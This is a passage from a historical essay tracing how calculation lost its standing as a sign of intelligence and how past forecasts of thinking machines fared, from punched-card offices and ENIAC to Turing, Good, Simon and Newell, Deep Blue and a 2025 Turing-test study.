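Comrie wanted to rent a Hollerith machine, which read numbers from punched cards, to calculate the positions of the Moon. The rental would cost about £264, the cards £100, the extra staff £234 and the electricity £9. The total was £607, compared with £500 a year for the old method. The office would also have to punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards before it could use the machine. Comrie argued that later gains in speed and accuracy would justify the initial cost.

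The planning grew too. For one set of tables about the Moon, Comrie could once say "Do the Moon Transit" to a single experienced calculator, who handed over the finished pages four or five months later. After the change, the job involved six or seven people and 100 to 120 separate sets of instructions. Comrie estimated that preparing work for the machines and their operators took up 20 to 30% of the whole job. The office was a year behind schedule at one point, but the new methods were at least 20% cheaper.

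A good part of that saving came from wages, because the new operators were young unmarried women, whom the office could pay less than the old experts. Georges Bolle, the head of accounting at a large French railway, had a similar experience and summed it up as "First organize, then mechanize."

The operators' work was exhausting. Bolle was obsessed with efficiency, yet he thought that six and a half hours a day of punching cards was the most anyone could do, and only for fourteen days in a row each month. In 1931 psychologists who studied railway operators counted sixteen steps in each calculation, from inserting the paper to clearing the numbers at the end. The movements could become automatic, but the operators still had to concentrate because they had to keep checking both the machine and the figures.

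So "mindless" is a poor description of the operators. Psychologists at the time regarded the ability to stay focused on something boring as one of the highest forms of conscious will. The French psychologist Théodule Ribot even thought it separated civilised people from "savages" and thieves. The women at the machines were using their minds intensely by that standard, but few people admired them for it.

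### Binet and the cashiers

People who were brilliant at mental arithmetic also lost prestige. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, admirers told stories about mathematicians such as Leonhard Euler and Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose childhood feats of calculation they saw as early signs of genius. By the end of the nineteenth century, psychologists were arguing that such mathematicians were exceptions, and that great calculators and great mathematicians were rarely the same people.

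In the 1890s Alfred Binet, who later helped devise the first practical intelligence test, ran a long series of experiments on two calculating prodigies, Jacques Inaudi and Pericles Diamandi. He also tested one prodigy against four cashiers from the Bon Marché, a Paris department store, who were used to adding prices in their heads. The best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplying by small numbers, but the prodigy beat all four when the problems had more digits.

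Binet concluded that the prodigies' real gifts were memory and strong concentration, at least with numbers. Drawing on his tests and earlier reports, he described them as a "natural family" of people who grew up poor, showed their talent early and were otherwise unremarkable or even backward.

The contest is good evidence that ordinary people with a lot of practice can come close to a prodigy on everyday sums, but weaker evidence about prodigies in general, since it involved only one. Missed schooling could also explain why prodigies seemed backward. *Extreme giftedness* (Graus, 2020) describes how child prodigies in nineteenth-century France toured as stage performers and rarely had regular schooling. Most of the calculators came from poor rural families. Their parents and managers turned down offers of education from patrons and even from the French Ministry of Education to keep the children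 performing. A child who spends those years on stage will probably know less than other children, whatever their natural ability.

The psychologists also explained away cases like Gauss by saying that such mathematicians lost their gift for calculation as their genius matured. This explanation meant that almost no example could count against the theory. The evidence does support the more modest conclusion that someone can be extremely fast at arithmetic without being good at mathematics.

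### Did anyone think the machines had minds?

Daston's central claim is that calculating machines led people to decide that "at least some calculation was mechanical, in the sense of being mindless", rather than that the machines were intelligent. The calculating prodigies' loss of status fits this well. Their abilities had not changed, but by the end of the nineteenth century they were displayed in vaudeville acts, and treatises on calculating machines gave prominent space to the argument that fast calculation had little to do with mathematical genius.

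Some writers, however, still regarded arithmetic as thought decades after Prony's workers had filled in their sheets. The 1847 notice and the *Edinburgh Review* article are examples. The article described Babbage's project as an attempt "to throw the powers of thought into wheel-work" and set out to explain how "inanimate matter" could carry out a process of reasoning. The president of the Astronomical Society had earlier praised Babbage for replacing an "intellectual process" with a mechanical one.

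It may be easier, though, to see a mind in a machine that you have never had to operate. Of the exceptions, the *Edinburgh Review* was promoting an unfinished machine, and the *Expounder*'s writer seems only to have read about one. The people who worked with calculators every day had other concerns. Comrie, for example, complained that his office's big Burroughs adding machine was too noisy for anyone in the room to concentrate.

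Much of Daston's evidence comes from administrators, engineers and psychologists, which is a limitation here. A superintendent asking the Admiralty for a bigger office would have had no reason to speculate about machine minds, so his silence is weak evidence of what the public believed. The claim is well supported for people who organised and studied calculation, but less certain for everyone else.

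If Daston is right, the change also explains why the spread of calculators produced so few forecasts of superintelligence. Someone who thinks arithmetic needs no mind would regard a better calculator much as they would a better loom, and would not treat the sale of 18,000 Arithmometers as evidence about when a machine will think.

### An early AI effect, or a discovery about arithmetic?

Arithmetic began to lose its standing as a sign of intelligence when Prony divided it among workers who needed no mathematical training, about eighty years before calculators came into wide use. Machines completed the process, but because the division of labour started it, the history doesn't fit the AI effect very well.

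That makes the change look more like a discovery. Prony's project showed that most of the work of making logarithm tables can be done by following simple steps, which would have been true even if nobody had ever built a calculator.

But part of the change was about status. Employers gave the work to the cheapest people who could do it, first schoolboys and later women. Some observatories paid women with college degrees half of what men earned. The low opinion of the task is hard to separate from the low opinion of the people doing it. Prestige had moved to planning and supervision by 1931, when the superintendent of the *Nautical Almanac* recommended reserving the two top posts for men, especially because machines now did most of the calculation.

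The discovery was also that arithmetic can be separated from mathematical insight, which is a narrower claim than that arithmetic is mindless. In people the two often go together, if only because children who learn long division at school usually learn many other things there too. An employer in 1900 could reasonably have used an arithmetic test to choose a clerk, and expected the winner to read a letter and notice a suspicious bill. The same score from an Arithmometer would not have implied that it could do either. A task can therefore be a fair test of intelligence in people but a poor milestone for machines, so it isn't dishonest to treat the two differently.

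This argument can be taken too far, because almost any task looks mindless once someone has broken it into small enough steps. If that disqualified a task, no machine that worked by following steps could count as intelligent, however many things it could do. It seems fairer to ask who worked out the steps. At the *Nautical Almanac* it was Comrie, who had to fit each calculation to the machines and write the instructions for their operators. An adding machine that needed this much help showed very little intelligence, but a machine that could have taken over Comrie's planning would have been much better evidence of it.

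## Electronic computers as "giant brains"

By the 1930s, people who organised calculation for a living regarded it as mindless work. Yet in February 1946, newspapers across the United States called an electronic calculating machine a brain.

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC for the US Army between 1943 and 1945. It weighed 30 tons, filled a 30-by-50-foot room and contained nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes, which can switch a current far faster than a wheel can turn. According to a War Department press release (1946), ENIAC could do an addition in 1/5,000 of a second and was 1,000 times faster than the most advanced general-purpose calculating machine before it.

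The Army wanted ENIAC to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. Existing machines could do only part of this work, so about 200 trained people, whose job title was "computer", had to finish the tables. The war ended before ENIAC was ready, so its first job was to test a design for the hydrogen bomb, and the calculation revealed several flaws in the design.

Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, describes how the mathematician Arthur Burks demonstrated the machine to reporters. Burks announced that he would add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button, and ENIAC finished before the reporters had looked up. It then calculated the path of a shell that would take 30 seconds to reach its target. ENIAC took 20 seconds to do this calculation, which took human computers three days.

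The demonstration left out the slow part, which was programming. Programmers had to rewire the whole machine for each new application, using cables that WHYY's *Mac or PC?* compares to an old telephone switchboard. The six women who did this had no manual. New Atlas reports that programming ENIAC took days and debugging took weeks. One of the women, Jean Bartik, recalled that users were originally meant to set up their own programs, but this proved too complicated, so ENIAC depended on specialists, as earlier calculating machines had depended on people like Comrie.

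### Why newspapers called it a brain

The War Department called ENIAC a "mathematical robot", but its press release said the machine could not do creative thinking. It said mathematicians and engineers would be needed more than ever to analyse each problem and set up the sequence of operations.

Many headline writers kept the robot image but left out the explanation. The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* announced "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein", and the *New York Post* wrote that ENIAC "Won't Mind the Baby - Yet". Other papers reported that ENIAC had done a hundred years of work in two hours, although the whole job had taken two weeks.

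Martin thinks reporters used metaphors because the subject was difficult and they were competing for readers. The organisers also had reasons to put on a show, because several leading computer builders considered ENIAC a waste of government money and its makers wanted public support for a successor. The old job title "computer" probably encouraged the metaphors too, since it was natural to describe a machine that replaced human computers in human terms.

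Martin studied 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947, relying mostly on their headlines. The recurring nouns for ENIAC were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the recurring qualities were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. Martin doesn't report how often each one appeared, but nine of the 26 headlines from 15 February reprinted in Martin's article use the word "brain" for the machine. Those in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the *Boston Daily Globe* do not. The articles came from the papers of two computer inventors, who may have been more likely to keep exciting articles.

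Martin argues that these headlines shaped public belief for decades. Surveys in 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 all found that a significant number of people still saw computers as "awesome thinking machines", though Martin gives no percentages. These people agreed, for instance, that computers can think like a human being and that there is no limit to what they can do. The surveys are decent evidence that the belief lasted. They are weak evidence that the headlines caused it, because there is no survey from before 1946 to compare them with, and by 1963 people had also seen plenty of films, advertisements and actual computers.

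People who denied that computers could think had their own motives. A Penn State article describes a cartoon in which a boss tells an employee that the firm has an electronic brain to do the thinking and doesn't pay him for it. Such jokes reflected a real fear of losing work, and the business-machine industry responded with a public relations campaign that included testimony before Congress.

None of the headlines gave a date for when a machine would surpass people at everything. Ballatore and Natale point out that the myth of the thinking machine is always set in a "near future". People can keep making that prediction after any number of disappointments, because the "near future" has no fixed date.

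### Berkeley, Hartree and Jefferson

The best-known defence of the brain metaphor was *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949) by Edmund Berkeley, an American who had worked on computing for an insurance company. Berkeley argued that a machine thinks because it can handle information, calculate, draw conclusions and choose between options.

The argument is hard to fault if thinking means only those operations, but then thinking is very common. Berkeley's book also described a tiny mechanical brain called Simon, which could handle only the numbers from 0 to 3. If Simon thinks, we can infer almost nothing about how close a machine is to a human mind from the fact that it thinks.

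Douglas Hartree, an English physicist, objected to the metaphor. He had spent 15 years on calculations about the structure of the atom, and the War Department used this work as its example of the drudgery ENIAC could remove. Hartree went to Philadelphia to try the machine and described it in the journal *Nature* as a calculating machine. When *The Times* of London followed this up with an article headed "An Electronic Brain", he complained in a letter to the editor, which the paper printed under the heading "A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought".

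Hartree was talking about the machines that existed. In 1949 he discussed Ada Lovelace's view that Babbage's Engine could not originate anything, and added that this did not rule out building equipment that would "think for itself". He thought it was an exciting open question whether anyone could do so. The British mathematician Alan Turing quoted this passage in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) and agreed with it. In 1946 Turing had told a newspaper that the computer he was designing would not be a complete substitute for the human brain.

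The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson set a much higher standard in a 1949 lecture. He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. The machine would also have to feel pleasure at its successes and grief when its valves fused.

Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this standard would make it impossible to know that other people think, since nobody can feel another person's thoughts. We normally settle the matter by conversation, as an examiner does when checking whether a student understands a poem or has just memorised it. This is a strong reply, but Jefferson could answer that we have more than conversation to go on with other people, because their brains are like ours.

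The disagreement matters less for dating superintelligence than it seems to, because Bostrom's definition concerns performance, and a machine could meet it without feeling anything. Jefferson's standard could not produce a date that anyone could check unless somebody first found a way to detect feelings in a machine.

### A machine that can run any procedure

ENIAC was general-purpose, but people had to move cables to change its task. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so people can give it a new task by loading new instructions. The first one ran in Manchester in 1948.

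Turing explained how this works. Each instruction is itself a number, such as 6809430217. The 17 at the end means "add", so the machine adds the number in memory position 6809 to the one in position 4302 and stores the result in 4302. Another kind of instruction makes the next step depend on a result. For example, if position 4505 contains 0, the machine jumps to the instruction in position 6707, and otherwise it continues in order. This lets it repeat a series of steps until some condition is met, whereas the user of a desk calculator has to decide when to stop.

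A single digital computer can do the work of many other machines. A table can completely describe any machine that clicks from one definite state to another, such as a wheel with three positions. For each state and input, the table lists the next state and the output. A computer that holds this table can look up each step and so behave exactly as the other machine would. Turing called digital computers universal for this reason.

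The computer needs enough speed and storage capacity. Turing measured storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in. The three-position wheel has a capacity of about 1.6, and the Manchester computer had a capacity of about 165,000.

In a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Turing concluded that if any machine can properly be called a brain, then any digital computer can. This follows only if a table of rules can describe the brain-like machine's behavior and the computer has enough storage and speed to imitate it.

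One version of the analogy with calculators fails for this reason. Turing suspected that people who doubted what machines could do were generalising from the thousands they had seen, each built for one limited purpose and useless for anything else. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. An adding machine will never play chess, but that is no evidence that a computer can't, because a computer needs only a different program.

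A sceptic who counts years of failure therefore has some reason to start in 1948 instead of 1645, which raises the ten-year estimate from Laplace's rule to about 11%.

But universality doesn't make a computer intelligent, because somebody still has to supply the procedure it carries out. In 1950 nobody had a procedure for noticing a suspicious invoice or comforting a friend. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, made a similar point when he replied to a high-school student who had asked about doing algebra by computer. He wrote that the machine could do only arithmetic, so some person had to know which arithmetic to ask for, and that faster machines would increase the need to train students in mathematics.

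A computer is therefore narrow only because of the program it is running. With a payroll program it is about as narrow as an Arithmometer, and with no program it can do nothing. From the 1940s, people no longer had to build a new machine for each mental task, but they still had to find the program, and we can't predict how long that will take from the fact that the machine is universal. Babbage's Analytical Engine was also universal in design, and nobody in 1840 could have used that fact to predict when a thinking machine would arrive.

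### Turing's forecast for 2000

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and has to work out which is which.

Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

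Turing based his figure of 10⁹ binary digits, or about 125 megabytes, on a guess about the brain. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ digits. He preferred the low end and assumed that only a small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking. He thought existing machines were probably fast enough, so the main problem was to write the program.

For that he did a short calculation. He could produce about 1,000 digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would write

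60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

which is about the required amount, if they threw nothing away. But the fifty years went into this sum and did not come out of it. With 600 programmers, the same reasoning gives five years. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and his friend Robin Gandy said that Turing meant the paper partly as propaganda, to persuade people that computers were more than calculating engines.

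He also suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments, instead of writing the whole program by hand.

In Turing's imitation game, a machine's skill at arithmetic is a handicap. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing may have intended the mistake, since he explains later that a machine would have to make errors on purpose, or its "deadly accuracy" would give it away.

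By 2000, an ordinary home computer could store far more than the predicted 10⁹ binary digits, but no program had passed the test.

### The test in 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-player version with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator had up to five minutes to message a person and an AI system on a split screen, and then decided which one was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

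Some systems received a persona, with instructions to act like a shy 19-year-old who is interested in internet culture, uses some slang and usually answers in fewer than five words. The others received only basic instructions and background information. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that the interrogators were paying attention. The last column below restates the results in Turing's terms.

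| System | Chosen as human by students | Chosen as human by online participants | Chosen as human overall | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
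| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

With the persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did much better than Turing had predicted. Interrogators chose it over the real human almost three times out of four. Even without the persona, interrogators overall identified it correctly less often than Turing's 70% limit, although the students did so 72% of the time.

ELIZA's score suggests that the limit was generous. ELIZA follows a few simple rules, yet it missed the limit by only seven points, partly because some interrogators thought an AI would never be so rude. This is a good reason to prefer Jones and Bergen's stricter standard, which is whether interrogators can do better than guessing.

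If Turing's forecast came true in 2025, it took about 75 years instead of the 50 he expected. An earlier study by the same researchers found that people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but its interrogators talked to only one player at a time, which makes the game easier for the machine. Turing's storage estimate was further off. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² binary digits in their usual format, or 6,500 times what he expected. A smaller system might also pass, so this may not be the minimum. He was closer on the method, since these systems learned their skills from text and feedback instead of having people program them line by line.

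It is less clear what passing the test showed about the machines. Jones and Bergen call it a measure of humanlikeness, and most of the interrogators made small talk. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games. A player who didn't know something that "any AI should know" was probably a person, and this was one of the most reliable clues. A machine could therefore fail in 2025 by seeming too clever, whereas in 1950 the hard part of seeming human was seeming intelligent.

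Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes the scant news coverage of GPT-4.5's success to the AI effect. That is probably part of the explanation, but five minutes of chat also tests only a small part of what people can do, and someone could have made that objection in 1950 without knowing which machine would pass. Turing's forecast about language is harder to judge, because headline writers were already describing machines as thinking in 1946, and people who do so today still get contradicted.

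### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Turing's forecast was about imitating a person, which is far short of superintelligence. He addressed the next stage in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme. As *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes him, he thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He did not estimate how many years this would take.

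The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, gave both an argument for superintelligence and a date for its arrival. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

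Good's argument fills the gap in the 1847 notice, because his machine can design machines by definition. But the definition assumes the hard part, and the argument includes no method for building the first such machine.

An explosion also depends on how quickly the improvements get harder. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later redesign takes half as long as the one before, any number of them will fit into two years. If each takes twice as long, ten redesigns will take 1,023 years. Good did not discuss the second possibility.

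Good did discuss what would happen just before the intelligence explosion. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if someone could build such a machine, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent, but he gave no reason for the factor of two.

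Good's date was that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He labelled this as his opinion. The paper offers several considerations that bear on it:

- **Storage.** A person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and a machine could already hold that many. Finding the right one at the right moment was the difficult part.
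- **Speed.** Large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, and computers would probably become about a million times faster than the brain in this respect.
- **Structure.** The brain has about five billion neurons in its cortex and does far more things at once than any computer of the time, so the machine would probably need a huge artificial neural network.
- **Money.** By about 1980, the achievements of people working closely with computers would encourage large grants.

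These considerations make the project sound possible, but the year 2000 doesn't follow from them. The money is the clearest example. Good estimated that simulating every neuron might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars per neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide more than £100 million, a thousandth of what someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth to the world. At the exchange rate of the time, that was about 1/350 of the estimated cost. Good didn't forecast how fast the cost of artificial neurons would fall, which could have closed the gap.

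His forecast about speed was also too optimistic. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million pulses per second, and home computer processors did not reach a billion until around 2000.

No ultraintelligent machine appeared in the twentieth century. Good had claimed only that one was more likely than not, and someone who gives events a 55% chance should expect to be wrong 45% of the time, so his miss is only mild evidence against his judgement. Like Turing, he predicted the method better than the date. He expected a large neural network that would learn by reinforcement and be very good with language, which is a fair description of GPT-4.5.

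By 1970 Good had an argument for concern that did not depend on predicting when an ultraintelligent machine would arrive. Even if the chance of one arriving soon was small, he wrote, the consequences would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

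## Chess programs and the forecasts built on them

Turing and Good had very little to measure when they guessed at dates. Chess gave forecasters a milestone everyone could agree on, a machine beating the world champion, and eventually ratings that measured how far the best programs were from reaching it.

### Why researchers chose chess

By the 1950s, few researchers thought fast arithmetic was a sign of intelligence, because people had written down the steps long before. Chess also has simple rules, but nobody could write down the steps for finding a good move, and checking every possibility takes far too long. If each player had only ten moves to choose from, looking six moves ahead would mean checking a million positions. Good players somehow ignore nearly all of these, and many researchers assumed that a machine would need something like human judgement to do the same.

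The mathematician Claude Shannon, who wrote an early paper on chess programming, admitted that the problem had no practical importance. He hoped that solving it would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems" that mattered more (quoted in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*).

According to a history of AI quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, the field's first researchers were convinced that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these in chess as easily as anywhere else. If they were right, a program that played great chess would contain most of what a general intelligence needs, and predicting when such a program would arrive would also roughly date general intelligence.

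According to the same history, many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and many brilliant people play mediocre chess. In the 1890s, Binet had reached a similar conclusion about calculating prodigies.

### The predictions of 1957

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had helped write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous book on the foundations of mathematics. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), a speech Simon gave in November 1957, made four predictions for the next ten years.

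Simon and Newell's argument went beyond chess. Computers had so far handled well-structured problems, which have numbers, a clear goal and a known procedure. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words, and there is no procedure for finding them. Simon and Newell thought computers could now start on problems like this by using heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but guarantee nothing. In extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they warn that successful examples "are still very few".

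| Prediction for 1967 | By the deadline | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | No. The best-known program scored one draw and four losses in its first tournament | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | No | A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and AI systems have since proved more important theorems |
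| A computer writes music that critics consider to have real aesthetic value | Doubtful | Arguably in the 1990s, with David Cope's program for imitating composers |
| Most theories in psychology take the form of programs, or of statements about programs | No | Still no, although such theories are common in research on memory and perception |

None of Simon and Newell's four predictions clearly came true on time, and three came true roughly thirty years late. They were better at judging what computers could do than how long it would take.

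Only the chess prediction is easy to score. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon took a piece by Cope's program for genuine Bach, but the music prediction specified critics. The words "important" and "new" in the theorem prediction also leave room for argument. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) describes an expert who praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. The program had proved that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and its proof dated back to about AD 300.

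Dreyfus, a philosopher, also examined the basis for the chess prediction. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a reduced six-by-six board. Another program played two "passable amateur games" in 1957. Newell, Shaw and Simon then wrote their own program and claimed in 1958 that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would provide the problem-solving power they needed. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat their program in 35 moves.

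Some people doubted the forecast immediately. One contemporary, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, remembered reading the articles about the program and laughing "because I knew too much about chess".

Simon and Newell made a much larger claim in the same speech. They said in "a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but they gave no date.

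### Were the early optimists typical?

Muehlhauser tracked down many early forecasts in their original context. He found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it.

In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists this among the field's overconfident predictions. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. This softens the prediction only slightly, because people have a comparative advantage in the jobs they do least badly relative to machines, even if machines are better at every job.

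Muehlhauser has a better case with a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot could travel around the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Good, however, really was an optimist. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be able to take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in 1994, give or take ten years.

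The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found is from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence:

- 27% expected them within 20 years.
- 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years.
- 42% expected to wait more than 50 years.

The first group was wrong, and the largest group, which expected to wait until after 2022, was the most accurate. But the respondents answered after several early projects had already disappointed, so the survey doesn't show what researchers thought in 1957.

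Most early papers on AI gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to publish one. Shannon thought in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait. Muehlhauser calls his review non-systematic, but it weakens the common argument that AI experts have always promised human-level machines within twenty years. People still quote some of the most famous experts, who did make that promise.

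### How Deep Blue won

In 1968 John McCarthy, who had named the field of AI, bet the Scottish chess champion David Levy that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy won the bet, although the Internet Chess Club (2025) notes that the program Chess 4.7 won one game against him in 1978 and drew another.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. It chose its moves in roughly this way:

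1. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on for many moves ahead. This is the search.
2. It gave the position at the end of each line a score, based on things like how many pieces each side had and how safe the kings were. This is the evaluation.
3. It worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would always choose what was best for itself, and played the move that came out highest.

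A program can skip much of this work. Suppose it has found that one move keeps the game level, and then finds that the opponent can answer a second move by winning a rook. It can reject the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they can't make that move any better.

Even with such shortcuts, Deep Blue needed enormous speed. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) estimates that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to process one position. IBM built a chip that only processed chess positions, at 2 to 2.5 million a second, and put 480 of them into the machine. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), also credit its success to a database of grandmaster games and a method of looking further ahead in critical lines.

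Very little of Deep Blue was useful outside chess. Its chips could process only chess positions, and its evaluation function contained facts about rooks and pawns. Search is more general, and programs for other games use it too, but it needs a complete list of legal moves and a way to score the results. Someone deciding whether to move to another city to look after a parent has neither. Deep Blue was therefore a narrower tool than a computer running a payroll program, because its special hardware was also limited to chess.

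In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. In 1996, after an earlier version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that it was possible to play chess without deep thinking, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings.

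Hofstadter had good reason to change his mind, even though doing so looks like the AI effect. Deep Blue could play at that level but couldn't discuss poetry, so he had to conclude that chess didn't need general intelligence. He did not dismiss every later success in the same way. In 2023, after seeing what language models could do, he said in an interview that AI might soon leave human intelligence far behind.

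### Dating chess by its ratings

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the gap between two players. If one player is D points ahead of the other, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 means about 91%.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects ratings for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, and each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. The computing power that programs used grew by about 38% a year, or tenfold every seven years, which would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points.

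Deep Blue's designers used a similar rule when they planned their hardware, and expected 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed. A rule like this can be used to estimate when a machine will catch up with the champion. A machine that is 300 points behind needs about 32 (10^1.5) times as much computing power. If computing power grows 38% a year, that takes about eleven years, or less if a company pays for special chips. In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Ray Kurzweil extended the trend in playing strength and expected computers to beat the best human players by 2000. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

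Simon and Newell's forecast looks very bold by comparison. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800, a beginner's level. The champion's strength was roughly 2,700 in today's terms, so a program would have had to gain 190 points a year to match it by 1967, five times the average pace that Thompson and colleagues later found. Simon and Newell could not have checked this in 1957 because there was no record of progress to extrapolate from.

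The trend was also steady. Swedish testers have rated chess programs since the 1980s by playing them against each other. AI Impacts found that the largest jump in these ratings between 1984 and 2018 equaled about four years of normal progress. It happened in 2008, and part of it came from the testers switching to faster computers.

The average rate of improvement gives only a rough date. A program that started at a rating of 800 in 1957 and gained 37.6 points a year would not have reached Kasparov's 1997 rating of about 2,795 until 2010, thirteen years after Deep Blue beat him. IBM's spending on hardware brought that win forward.

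It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from hardware. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in strength, but they also cite a study in which a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched Kasparov. Better software must therefore have contributed a great deal. Hardware and software both improved almost every year, so anyone comparing ratings with computing power can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

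Forecasters could predict when a chess program would beat the human champion because they had a rating that measured progress, a champion whose rating marked the target, and decades of steady improvement. General intelligence has no accepted rating, so a good chess forecast didn't give them a date for AGI.

### How long programs took to pass people

Chess programs also show how quickly machines improve once they can compete with people at all. Some forecasters expect AI to go from ordinary human ability to genius very quickly, because the gap between an average person and Einstein seems tiny next to the gap between a mouse and a person. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, objects that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players before they surpassed Kasparov. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* describes this evidence as very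 convincing overall, despite earlier finding the argument for a quick jump "really convincing".

Researchers at AI Impacts collected similar figures for other tasks.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner level, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner level, about 1956 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner level, 1987 or earlier | Above the best human, 2017 | More than 30 |
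| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner level, 1998 | Strong professional level, 2018 | About 20 |
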